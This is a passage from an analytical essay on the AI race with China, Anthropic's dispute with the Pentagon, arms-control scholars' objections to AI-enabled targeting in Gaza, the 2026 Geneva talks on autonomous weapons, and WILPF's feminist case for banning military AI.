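Amodei's September essay is closer to what Aschenbrenner had in mind. In it, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that the United States could keep its lead under coordinated pacing. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, soon used the race argument against him. Amodei had helped make that reply persuasive by telling the incoming administration, in a January 2025 op-ed with a co-author, that it could establish "a historic advantage for the U.S. and the free world" (Amodei, 2025). Politicians who have spent years hearing that the lead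 is vital will find it hard to give any of it up.

The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy harms American security, whatever one's ethical views. Nobody knows how to control AGI, so the first country to build it could be the first to lose control of it. Aschenbrenner can answer that a lead would give the United States time to learn how, but whether the lead is long enough depends on how long the solution takes. A two-year lead would be enough if the solution took six months, but if it took ten years, the United States would need an agreement with China.

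In these replies, the critics accept that caution takes time, but they give good reasons to doubt that a national lead would provide that time.

### The authoritarian winner

*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an article in the left-wing American magazine *Current Affairs*, argues that "authoritarian" describes how a government treats its own people, and that the better test is whether a state threatens others. The article says the United States does badly on that test, describing the country's president as an imperialist who had just invaded one country and was trying to starve another.

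This addresses part of the fear of conquest, though Aschenbrenner can point to Beijing's designs on Taiwan. It does less to address the fear of permanent dictatorship, which would be a disaster for more than a billion Chinese people even if China never invaded another country. But Aschenbrenner's strategy wouldn't prevent that either. He would promise China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits, so the Communist Party would stay in power with better technology. An American victory might protect people outside China from the Party, but he can't claim it would do much more than that.

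Trying for a decisive lead is itself dangerous. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that democracies need enough strength to deter aggression, but asks how China would react if the United States were gaining an overwhelming advantage. Aschenbrenner had already said that he expects "tremendous" incentives for a first strike, because whoever is behind will want to disable the leader's computing clusters before it is too late. He proposes offering China a deal once it is clearly losing, but that is also when China would be most tempted to attack.

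Kerry McInerney, who studies race and technology at Cambridge, argues in *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024) that American talk of an AI arms race revives the "yellow peril", an old racist fear of East Asians as a threat to Western civilisation. This does little to rebut Aschenbrenner, whose complaints are largely about what the Chinese government has done, such as putting a million Uyghurs in camps. Those things remain true however racist the surrounding language may be.

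The charge becomes relevant when a stereotype replaces evidence about how China will behave. Testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) said that the Communist Party wants "run-the-table dominance" and does not seek coexistence. If that fully described China's position, there would be little point in bargaining. But Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that Chinese officials pushed back against calls for a slowdown, while people in technology and policy were sceptical but did not reject the idea, much like their American counterparts. Hostile language could also reduce public support for a deal. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary increased public resistance to cooperating against common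 threats, though the letter's writer admits that the study did not cover political leaders.

### Who decides in a democracy

Aschenbrenner values democracies for correcting their mistakes, but voters and courts can't correct mistakes they don't know about. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West point out that commercial secrecy shields the companies that develop AI and military classification shields its use. Aschenbrenner would add to the secrecy, since he wants to lock down the labs against Chinese spies. This is a serious problem for his argument, because secrecy weakens the error correction that he thinks makes a democratic winner safer.

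Khlaaf and West also ask who decides how many deaths are acceptable. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who held that in a democracy experts estimate a danger and public institutions decide how much of it to accept. No public institution has set those limits for AI, so the companies that build and test the models set them instead, which Khlaaf and West regard as a mark of autocracy. They conclude that rushing AI into the armed forces does not help democracies "maintain the lead", because it makes them less democratic.

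The race argument omits this real drawback. But an authoritarian winner could still be worse, because a country that runs its weapons programmes undemocratically can still vote out its government. Someone who believes in a democratic lead could accept the criticism in full and ask Congress to set the limits. Amodei has partly adopted this position. He wrote in June that he doubts anyone can safely entrust AI fully to "either governments or companies", and suggested that judges or a legal review panel might hold an off switch for autonomous weapons.

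### Anthropic's red lines

In his January 2026 strategy for an "AI-first" military, Hegseth told Pentagon officials that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed the risks of imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what its developers intend. He also told them to write contracts that allow any lawful use of the AI they buy.

Anthropic already had a $200 million Pentagon contract and a partnership with the defence contractor Palantir, as The Decoder noted that month. In February it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human approval. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. Amodei objected that today's AI is not reliable enough for such weapons. In June he wrote that there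 was "a legitimate case" for using them against foreign adversaries, but none for using them against Americans. Better models could therefore remove his objection to their use against foreign adversaries.

Anti-militarists had objected to much more than full autonomy. Current Affairs accused Amodei of working to hand AI's power to "the world's most lethal military machine". WILPF and the other signatories of the June statement on AI in warfare do not trust human approval to make AI-enabled targeting safe. Their criticism also applies to Anthropic's position, since a ban on full autonomy still allows software to pick targets as long as a person approves each strike. Ruling out two uses can also make the others seem acceptable. But Anthropic lost a large customer by refusing, and the dispute drew public attention to the terms on which the Pentagon buys AI. Red lines legitimize the remaining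 uses mainly if people mistakenly think they cover every unacceptable use, and the dispute gave peace groups a chance to ask why Anthropic had ruled out so few.

The case is awkward for Khlaaf and West's principle that technologists should not decide how much risk the public bears. By that principle, Anthropic should not have decided it for the armed forces, which is close to what the Pentagon argued. But Congress had set few limits on autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" covered a great deal, and the decision fell to Hegseth, an appointed official, and Anthropic's chief executive rather than to legislators.

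### Pacing and the talks with China

On 28 July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing "automated AI development", in which AI does the work of AI research. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported a higher count the next day in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted the means to slow down later and were not asking anyone to slow down yet.

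Anthropic has taken different positions on slowing AI development. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reported that in June the company called for a globally coordinated slowdown or temporary pause. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first. He instead outlined legislation that included risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He also admitted that being ahead "accelerates the field". This weakens the argument that a lead gives more time for safety, since a leader that speeds up its rivals loses the time it hoped to gain.

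None of the five principles he listed is about military use. Congress could enact all of them without withdrawing any weapons, and the coalition he described in June would still build drones.

Amodei also wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls on chips. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" and to give that up in exchange for a deal that binds both countries. *Against Aschenbrenner* traces the difficulty of coordinating to securitization. Drawing on the work of Nathan Sears, it argues that governments failed to remove threats to all of humanity in the twentieth century because they put the survival of their own nations first, and that Aschenbrenner's talk of the free world's survival would repeat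 that mistake.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have nonetheless started talking about AI. At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). They did agree to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, just after the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Trump still rejected global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

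The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how this would work. An officer who approves a long list of targets that software drew up in seconds is "involved", so the understanding may allow the practice that ICRAC and WILPF oppose. But the two governments did begin negotiating before either had won the race, whereas Aschenbrenner recommended winning first. His warning about cheating remains untested, because they have not yet agreed to anything that either would gain much by breaking.

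Amodei regards a democratic lead as a margin for safety, but the promise of one has done little to reassure people on the other side of the race. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, sees it as a reason to keep building. He wrote in September that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", because other companies would carry on without him. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) also quotes him as saying that cutting-edge AI should be open and cheap for everyone, and that he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control it.

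## The arms-control scholars' case against faster targeting

Armed forces usually justify adopting AI by the need to find and strike targets before the enemy does, a narrower reason than national supremacy. ICRAC, the committee of arms-control scholars, disputed this in its submission to the UN Secretary-General on 11 April 2025. The General Assembly had invited views on military AI in general, but ICRAC wrote almost entirely about AI-enabled targeting.

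### Five concerns about targeting software

Software that picks out militants learns from examples that people have labeled. ICRAC objects that labels such as "operative" or "affiliate" are vague, and that the target group often has no clear boundary. If analysts apply such a label to everyone on the payroll of a government run by an armed group, including clerks and paramedics, the software learns to find people who live like clerks and paramedics. It will still do well in tests that use the same labels. ICRAC therefore thinks these systems threaten the principle of distinction, the legal duty to tell combatants from civilians, although their supporters promise greater accuracy.

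ICRAC also objects to how armies get the data, and this objection applies even if the software makes no mistakes. It cites a Human Rights Watch finding that Israel's targeting tools in Gaza rely on constant surveillance of all Palestinian residents there. Israel collected some of the data before the war that began in October 2023, in ways that ICRAC considers incompatible with human rights law.

Mass surveillance changes how an army finds its enemies. ICRAC describes a shift from recognising people who visibly pose a threat to "discovering" threats in surveillance data, through statistics, suspicion and guilt by association. Because fighters are rare in most populations, software that sounds accurate can still flag more civilians than fighters. In a hypothetical territory with a million adults, of whom 10,000 are fighters, software that flags 90% of the fighters and 1% of everyone else would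 flag 9,000 fighters and 9,900 civilians.

ICRAC states the older standard too strictly, though, when it ties legitimate targets to an "imminent military threat". International humanitarian law lets an army attack enemy soldiers who are asleep in their barracks. But the army needs good grounds for believing that they are soldiers, and a similarity between two people's phone records is weak evidence of that.

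Patterns from the past can also stop holding once fighting starts. If the software has learned that militants change phones often, it will make mistakes when bombing forces thousands of families to flee and share whatever phones still work. Fresh data would help, but Peter Asaro, a co-founder of ICRAC, warned diplomats that such data are hard to get in a war zone when he delivered ICRAC's *Statement on Technical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025) on 13 May. He added that engineers would have to retest the system after each substantial update, because an update can break something that used to work.

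ICRAC's last concern is that software can nominate targets faster than people can check them, which increases the danger to civilians and leaves less opportunity to calm a conflict by other means.

### What is known about Gaza

Israeli forces have reportedly used a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings as targets and another, Lavender, to rate people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Much of what the public knows about them comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed intelligence officers for +972 Magazine. The officers told him in 2024 that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army's own check of a sample had found it wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate held throughout, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm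 that it was a man. Another source complained that the training data had included civil defence workers, which is the labelling problem that worries ICRAC.

The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants, and described its software as a tool that helps analysts cross-check intelligence. Abraham's sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't settle the matter without records that the army hasn't released. But several officers gave consistent accounts, and the military's description of the software could be accurate even if analysts spent only 20 seconds on each target.

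### How the time for checking shrinks

More nominations leave reviewers less time to check each target, unless the army adds reviewers. In an example with invented numbers, ten reviewers who each work eight hours a day have a daily total of 4,800 minutes. The table shows how long they can spend on each target as nominations rise, and how many reviewers the army would need to keep that time at 48 minutes.

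| Targets nominated per day | Minutes per target with 10 reviewers | Reviewers needed for 48 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 240 | 2 |
| 100 | 48 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4.8 | 100 |
| 5,000 | about 1 | 500 |

At 20 seconds per target, the same ten people could get through 14,400 in a day.

More accurate software doesn't necessarily solve this. If a system nominates 100 targets a day and 10% are wrong, it makes 10 mistakes a day. An improved version might halve the error rate but nominate 1,000 targets a day, which would mean 50 mistakes and a tenth of the time to look at each target. The army could truthfully report that its targeting had become more accurate while it attacked more people by mistake.

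The illustration assumes that a proper review takes as much work as before. Software that gathers the relevant photographs and intercepted calls in one place might cut a 48-minute review to ten minutes with no loss of care. At 1,000 nominations a day, however, the reviewers would have less than five minutes for each. Whether they can exercise judgement depends on how many targets each of them has to handle, and commanders can refuse to accept more nominations than their staff can check. ICRAC therefore goes too far when it writes that faster target generation makes human judgement impossible or meaningless.

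### Is the logic circular?

Commanders who want more targets, sooner, appeal to "decision-advantage", the ability to decide and act before the enemy can. ICRAC says the supposed need for speed rests on "a circular logic" that perpetuates an arms race. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Rivals are automating their targeting, so our forces must decide faster.
2. Our forces can decide faster only by automating more.
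3. Rivals see us automating and conclude that they must decide faster too.

This is an ordinary security dilemma, in which each army speeds up in response to the other. It isn't strictly circular reasoning, because a general who says "they are getting faster, so we must" hasn't assumed the conclusion and may be right about the enemy. The distinction matters because showing that the argument was circular would refute it, whereas two armies can understand a security dilemma perfectly well and still be stuck in it.

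An army can also create its own demand for more automation, without any rival. It installs software that nominates more targets than its staff can check, then buys more software to do the checking. Gaza looks closer to this, since Hamas had no known automated targeting system for Israel to outpace. Israel had instead been short of targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli armed forces, said in 2023 that the military had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a machine had then produced 100 a day. Reassurance between rivals would not reduce this kind of demand.

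Where there is a rival, governments could break the loop at any of its three steps. ICRAC concentrates on the first, calling the link between fast targeting and military success, or longer-term political results, "questionable at best". How much speed helps depends on the target. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, so a slow defence is useless, but speed matters less when the target is a house, which will be in the same place tomorrow.

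At the second step, an army could hire more reviewers or cap the number of nominations. A country can do this alone, though it would spend more or miss some targets. Breaking the third step takes an agreement, and each side would want to know that the other was keeping it. Compliance is hard to check for targeting because satellites can't show how long an officer spent on a name. Armies could keep secure logs of every review, but they would be reluctant to show them to an enemy.

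### Companies, universities and the demand for speed

Asaro told the diplomats that private technology companies were accelerating the production and promotion of autonomous weapons, and denied that they were inevitable or necessary. He said that testing these weapons is slow and that methods for verifying AI in weapons do not yet exist, "if they are possible at all". But he named no company and did not show that promotion had led any government to buy something it would otherwise have rejected.

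*Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) offers better evidence of how promises about AI meet military demand in universities. It examines the Pentagon's calls for research proposals. The researchers downloaded 46,175 calls from the US government's public grants database, kept the 9,292 from the Defense Department, and discarded everything that wasn't a PDF, which left 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023. They made the collection searchable and grouped yearly reissues of the same call by their nearly identical titles. They also sorted passages into 40 themes with a topic model, a program that finds words that tend to occur together.

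These tools helped them choose which documents to read closely. They did not try to measure how common each kind of claim was, so the study is good evidence of what officials wanted from particular programmes and weaker evidence about the Pentagon as a whole. Calls for proposals also state only what officials hoped for, and the study does not trace which projects won money or which of them ended up in a weapon.

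Widder and colleagues conclude that the label "basic" research lets researchers avoid moral questions about work that the Pentagon is steering towards war. Many academics consider basic research more acceptable than weapons work because it has no particular use in view. But the 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, which invited "blue sky" ideas, required a connection to long-term national security needs. An Army call addressed to historically Black colleges suggested that research on laser sensing could help aim artillery.

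They also noticed a habit of argument they call "one small problem", in which officials praise a technique, concede that it doesn't yet work in realistic conditions, and ask for research to close the gap. Suchman had found that the 2021 commission on AI also treated failures as a reason to invest more. But people outside the armed forces argue this way too. Someone asking for cancer research would also describe a promising treatment and what is still wrong with it. The criticism would be stronger with evidence that the Pentagon kept funding work on a problem after it had proved insoluble.

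The history of deep learning, the method behind today's AI, only partly supports the study's argument. In 2017 and 2018 officials complained of its "crippling fragility", and several calls forbade applicants to use it. From about 2020 they increasingly treated AI as inevitable, while still listing serious faults. A call from that year declared that "the world finds itself in a race" to deploy AI, whether or not having it amounts to power. That is a poor reason to join a race, but deep learning had also improved a great deal by then, which was a legitimate reason to reconsider it. The earlier refusals also show that the Pentagon could turn down a fashionable technology.

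To study battlefield uses, Widder and colleagues read a selection from 101 search results for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. In 2010, when American strategy centred on insurgents, DARPA wanted a "smart camera" that could watch a place, learn what was normal there and alert soldiers to anything odd. By 2019 DARPA was asking for ways to increase "lethality" in "an era of eroding dominance", and blaming "peer competitors" for the erosion. In 2021 it sought to assemble chains of sensors and weapons "at mission speed". In these documents, DARPA wanted to automate surveillance before it began citing rivals as the reason automation was necessary.

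Researchers may have helped create that wish. New techniques appeared in the calls shortly after they became prominent in academic papers, which suggests the Pentagon was partly asking for whatever computer scientists were already excited about. In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) conclude that AI researchers share responsibility for the resulting weapons and should refuse military money when they can. They point to the Google employees who campaigned against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and slowed the company's return to military work. The campaign did not stop that return, and several years later Google signed a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government and military.

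### The military reply

Military planners answer mainly that better information spares civilians and that a slower force loses. Widder and colleagues quote a 2022 DARPA call whose listed benefits of autonomy included faster operations, less mental strain on soldiers, and more distance between soldiers and danger.

The humanitarian argument for targeting software is plausible. An analyst watching one video feed may miss the children in the next courtyard, and software that watches ten feeds might spot them in time to stop the strike. The 2021 commission's figure for misidentified targets in Afghanistan shows how much room there was for improvement, but not that AI reduces such errors. A fair test would compare strikes planned with and without the software under the same rules. ICRAC has no such comparison, and the armies that could make one keep the data secret.

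Asaro argued that the heavy use of AI in current wars suggests instead that it leads to more harm to civilians. He warned that a weapon's technical precision doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it with discrimination or proportionality. In Gaza, for example, the army decided early in the war that it could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on a single junior militant, according to Abraham's sources. Perfect identification of militants would not have saved those civilians. But this rule also makes it difficult to blame the software for the death toll, since commanders with such rules could have killed a great many people using lists that analysts had drawn up by hand.

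The armed forces can cite Ukraine as evidence that speed matters. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, quotes Hegseth as saying that drones account for most of the year's casualties there, and cites a New York Times report that they have made tanks and helicopters largely obsolete at the front. An army without drones would clearly be in trouble, but it doesn't follow that the army with the fastest targeting software wins, because human pilots fly many of these drones and both sides have them. The Ukrainian evidence is strongest for weapons that must react to a moving enemy, and has little bearing on compiling long lists of people to bomb in their homes.

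Faster targeting can also endanger the side that uses it. Asaro warned that a faulty sensor could falsely indicate an attack and start or widen a war before anyone noticed the mistake. Leaders who overestimate a system they don't understand might strike first. Planners should weigh these risks against the battles that a faster force could win.

### The talks in Geneva

The purpose of a treaty would be to break the loop at its third step. In 2023 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and works by consensus, told an expert group to formulate elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. The group has been developing a draft since 2024. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later more than 70 supported it as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's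 *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

The General Assembly, where a majority is enough, has been much more enthusiastic. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023 by 164 votes to 5 (Stop Killer Robots, *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*). The vote in November 2025 was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). In the latest vote, before the Geneva conference, 163 states voted in favour (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). These resolutions urge governments to act but do not bind them.

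The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the European Union's speaking rights, so delegates spent the week in informal sessions. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia said existing humanitarian law was enough.

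Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed during the last night. At around two on Saturday morning, states were still to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" under the draft. Russia reportedly objected to both the verb and the prohibitions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to work out a text, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Løvold, who favours a treaty, points out that Russia and the United States each keep a veto.

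The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately. Thöni has a point, because under the consensus rule the realistic alternative may have been no mandate at all. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the result was disappointing "but could have been much worse" (*States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026).

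Even a binding treaty might miss much of what ICRAC wrote about in April 2025. The Geneva talks are about weapons that work without human intervention, so an officer's 20-second approval might satisfy the treaty, as it might the understanding between Trump and Xi. Negotiators could cover such cases by defining how much control is enough, perhaps with a minimum standard for review. Otherwise, military AI as a whole is discussed separately in the General Assembly. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports a vote there of 166 to 5 in November 2025, with the United States and Russia again opposed.

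Supporters of a ban could also negotiate among themselves outside the convention, as Norway and others did in the Oslo Process, which led to a treaty on cluster munitions in 2008. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that this will depend on what the next two years produce and on whether the states that want a treaty have the will to act. No single country could veto such a treaty. But the United States and Russia stayed out of the cluster munitions treaty, and if they stayed out of this one, each would have as much reason as before to automate faster than the other.

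## The feminist peace case for banning military AI

WILPF wants governments to give up every military use of AI, including software that plans an army's supplies. The treaty that diplomats discussed in Geneva would cover only weapons that work without human intervention. Ray Acheson gave WILPF's reasons in the submission it sent to the UN Secretary-General on 7 April 2025. The General Assembly had asked for views on areas other than autonomous weapons, which, according to the Centre for Feminist Foreign Policy, had been the main subject of the international debate for ten years.

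### Five arguments against military AI

Acheson first argues that emotion can stop a person from killing. Unlike software, a soldier may pity someone, hesitate or refuse an order. Supporters of military AI see the lack of emotion as an advantage, because a machine that feels no fear or anger might obey the laws of war more reliably than people do. Acheson replies that such a machine would feel no mercy either, and that no amount of data can replace the judgement of someone who understands the value of a life.

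Which side is right depends on whether the crime is ordered. Software won't shoot prisoners in revenge for a dead friend. But if a government orders a massacre, its soldiers' reluctance may be the last obstacle, and replacing them with software would remove it. The same distinction applies to rape, which some supporters of autonomous weapons expect them to reduce. Conway (2020), in *Smashing the Patriarchy*, answers that armies sometimes use sexual violence deliberately, and that a machine would carry out an order to commit it. This is a good reply about rape as a policy, but not about the rapes that soldiers commit without orders.

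Acheson also expects AI to make wars easier to start. Drones already let operators kill from thousands of miles away without risking their own lives, which makes it politically easier to use force. AI would extend this and make it harder to decide whether the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer should be held responsible for a wrongful death.

The part of the argument about reliability is weaker now. Acheson cites press coverage of a 2024 government trial in which AI summarised information worse than people in every respect, but models have improved enormously since then. The point about mercy doesn't depend on how well the models work.

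The argument about bias is also partly about accuracy. Face recognition works less well on darker skin, so a weapon that relied on it could pick out the wrong people. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Being Weaponised*, Varella (2025) reports a warning from Shimona Mohan of the UN's disarmament research institute that such systems might mistake women for objects or civilian men for combatants. Better data could reduce these errors, but it would not help if an army chose to target people by ethnicity or religion, since a more accurate machine would only do that more effectively. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International likewise told Varella that software that is 99.9% accurate can still do harm if police use it mainly against Black and Brown communities.

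Acheson is also concerned about bias against men. Conway recalls that under President Obama the CIA counted every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant unless intelligence proved him innocent after his death. In Gaza, an officer who used Lavender reportedly spent his 20 seconds on each target mainly confirming that it was a man. Acheson calls this gender-based violence, because it treats being male as a sign of being a fighter. It is a very weak sign in the previous section's hypothetical territory, which has 10,000 fighters among a million adults. If all the fighters and half the adults are men, only 2% of the men are fighters. Checking a target's sex would catch the women whom the software had flagged by mistake, but it would not protect the 490,000 men who aren't fighters.

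Privacy matters to Acheson because data about civilians can end up in targeting systems. Lisa Ling, a former US Air Force technical sergeant quoted in the submission, fears this will happen to private data that technology companies obtain through their ties to government. Acheson also cites the law professor Asaf Lubin, who argues that the duty of care in international humanitarian law covers collecting intelligence as well as attacking. If Lubin is right, an army could break the law by how it gathers data, even before it attacks.

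The environmental argument rests almost entirely on evidence about civilian AI. Acheson cites a Guardian analysis that put real emissions from data centres owned by Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple about 662% above the official figures for 2020 to 2022, and a Goldman Sachs forecast that data centres' demand for power would grow by 160% by 2030. Military AI will add to this, but Acheson doesn't estimate by how much. The same objection applies to civilian uses such as banking, and Acheson is consistent in asking governments to reduce the use of AI in general.

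Lastly, Acheson argues that military AI keeps spreading because companies profit from it and governments fear their rivals. The main example is Anduril, an American defence start-up. It began in 2017 with surveillance systems for military bases, then built surveillance towers on the Mexican border, and later won contracts for attack drones. In January 2025 it announced a billion-dollar factory that could eventually make tens of thousands of autonomous systems and weapons a year. Anduril's history shows how easily one firm can move from surveillance to weapons, but it doesn't prove that one leads to the other, because a company that had planned to sell weapons from the start might have followed the same path.

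### Why regulation is not enough for WILPF

Taken separately, most of these arguments support something less than a total ban.

| Argument | Uses it counts against | A narrower remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Decisions to use force | Require a person to make each decision, with enough time |
| Bias | Targeting, surveillance, detention | Ban weapons that select people by their characteristics |
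| Privacy | Surveillance and intelligence | Keep civilians' personal data from armed forces |
| Environment | Anything that needs large data centres | Limit the energy and water they use |
| Profit and arms racing | Everything armed forces buy | Restrict contracts and lobbying |

Acheson rejects regulation because of the last argument, writing that "governance is insufficient in the face of the profits and power" that developers seek. The submission doesn't spell out the reasoning, but it appears to be that a rule permitting some military AI would leave in place an industry that profits from it. That industry would press for more exceptions, with support from armed forces worried about their rivals. A complete ban would remove both the industry and the exceptions it could seek to widen.

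A total ban would cost companies more than a partial rule, and companies powerful enough to defeat a partial rule could presumably also prevent a total ban. A total ban is therefore much harder to get, though it may be easier to defend once it exists.

### Why restraint looks weak

Many peace groups could make most of this case. WILPF's feminism adds an explanation of why governments so often find weapons reasonable and restraint naive. That explanation owes much to *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987). Carol Cohn was one of ten women among 48 college teachers at a two-week workshop on nuclear strategy in the summer of 1984. She then spent a year at a university centre with the civilian experts who worked out the reasoning behind American nuclear policy. She went to their lectures, interviewed their students and learned their jargon.

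The experts used "clean" for bombs that release more of their energy as blast and less as radiation, and "collateral damage" for the people the bombs would kill. One lecturer said that "to disarm is to get rid of all your stuff", and Cohn wondered how, if disarmament meant emasculation, any "real man" could consider it. Nobody talked about peace. The closest term was "strategic stability", which meant a balance between weapons, and anyone who said "peace" instead sounded like a "soft-headed activist".

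For a while Cohn asked her questions in plain English, and the men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded no matter how well informed the questions were. When she switched to jargon, they answered at length, but she could no longer express her own concerns. Eventually she could talk about nuclear weapons for days without thinking of the people they would burn.

She came to believe that the experts' theories were about weapons and left people out. One analysis she read concluded that a country that launched a nuclear first strike would end up "worse off" than its victim because it would have used up more missiles. The analysis did not count the damage to the victim's cities from perhaps a thousand nuclear explosions. A ranking of countries by their lead in AI can leave people out in the same way.

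Cohn also objected to the experts' argument that, because nobody could know Soviet intentions, the United States had to prepare as if the Soviets meant to use everything they had. She thought planners who ask only what a rival can do soon assume it intends to do it. In the earlier game about two states deciding whether to race, this assumption would lower each state's confidence in the other without any new evidence.

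The study is good evidence of how one group of experts talked, but weaker evidence that ideas about masculinity shaped what they recommended, because a man who asked questions in plain English might have met the same contempt. Cohn herself liked many of the men, warned against inferring their motives from their sexual imagery, and still wanted to know what part their way of reasoning actually played in the build-up of nuclear weapons.

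Her experience also complicates Acheson's first argument. If decent people can learn to discuss mass killing without feeling anything, keeping a person in charge of a weapon doesn't guarantee that emotion will restrain its use. This may be another reason to prefer a ban to human control.

Acheson applied this analysis to AI in a 2020 paper, *Autonomous weapons and patriarchy*. Acheson's summary of the paper, in *New publications provide feminist perspectives on autonomous weapon systems* (2020), asks campaigners to confront these weapons as products of wider structures of violence, as well as devices to prohibit. In *Feminist and Queer Perspectives on the Violence of Weaponised Security*, Acheson calls them "categorisation machines" that would sort people by race, sex and other markers. The essay also describes officials of nuclear-armed states dismissing abolitionists as naive and emotional.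 Conway adds that people in security policy value rationality, strength and assertiveness, and discount empathy because it is associated with women. If so, officials may dismiss the argument that emotion restrains killing precisely because the argument is about emotion.

There is some evidence of this in debates about AI. *A 'Male' Future?* (2018) analysed texts from the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and found that arguments against a ban tended to present a country willing to use them as a male protector. In Paris in February 2025 the US vice president, JD Vance, said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", a line that Acheson quotes. The phrase makes caution sound like nervousness, much as Cohn's experts did. But Vance may have believed that safety rules would make the United States lose its lead, and he could have made the same argument in gentler words.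 Showing that gendered language affects policy would require cases where leaders chose differently once that language was gone.

None of these writers claims that women are naturally peaceful. Cohn thought anyone could absorb the experts' way of thinking, "man or woman, hawk or dove", and Acheson says that technology carries the same biases whatever the engineer's gender. Hiring more women to build weapons would therefore not satisfy either of them. Their argument is more plausible than a theory about men's nature, but it is harder to test, because a hawkish woman in office doesn't count against it.

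These feminists instead ask what keeps an ordinary person safe. Conway's answer includes housing, food, education and healthcare, which she would fund from defence budgets. Acheson would go further and abolish armies and police forces while building up systems of care.

### What the money shows

Acheson's case against regulation depends on profit. The anthropologist Roberto González reported in 2024, for the Costs of War project at Brown University, that venture-capital firms had put nearly $100 billion into military technology start-ups from 2021 through 2023. A figure of about $28 billion in contracts from military budgets between 2018 and 2022 comes from Jack Poulson of Tech Inquiry, a non-profit research group. By Acheson's figures, Microsoft won $13.5 billion of this, Amazon $10.2 billion and Alphabet, Google's parent company, $4.3 billion.

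Neither total measures spending on AI, because military start-ups make many other things, and armed forces also buy ordinary cloud storage and office software from large technology companies. Venture capital doesn't measure profit either, since investors are betting on future sales.

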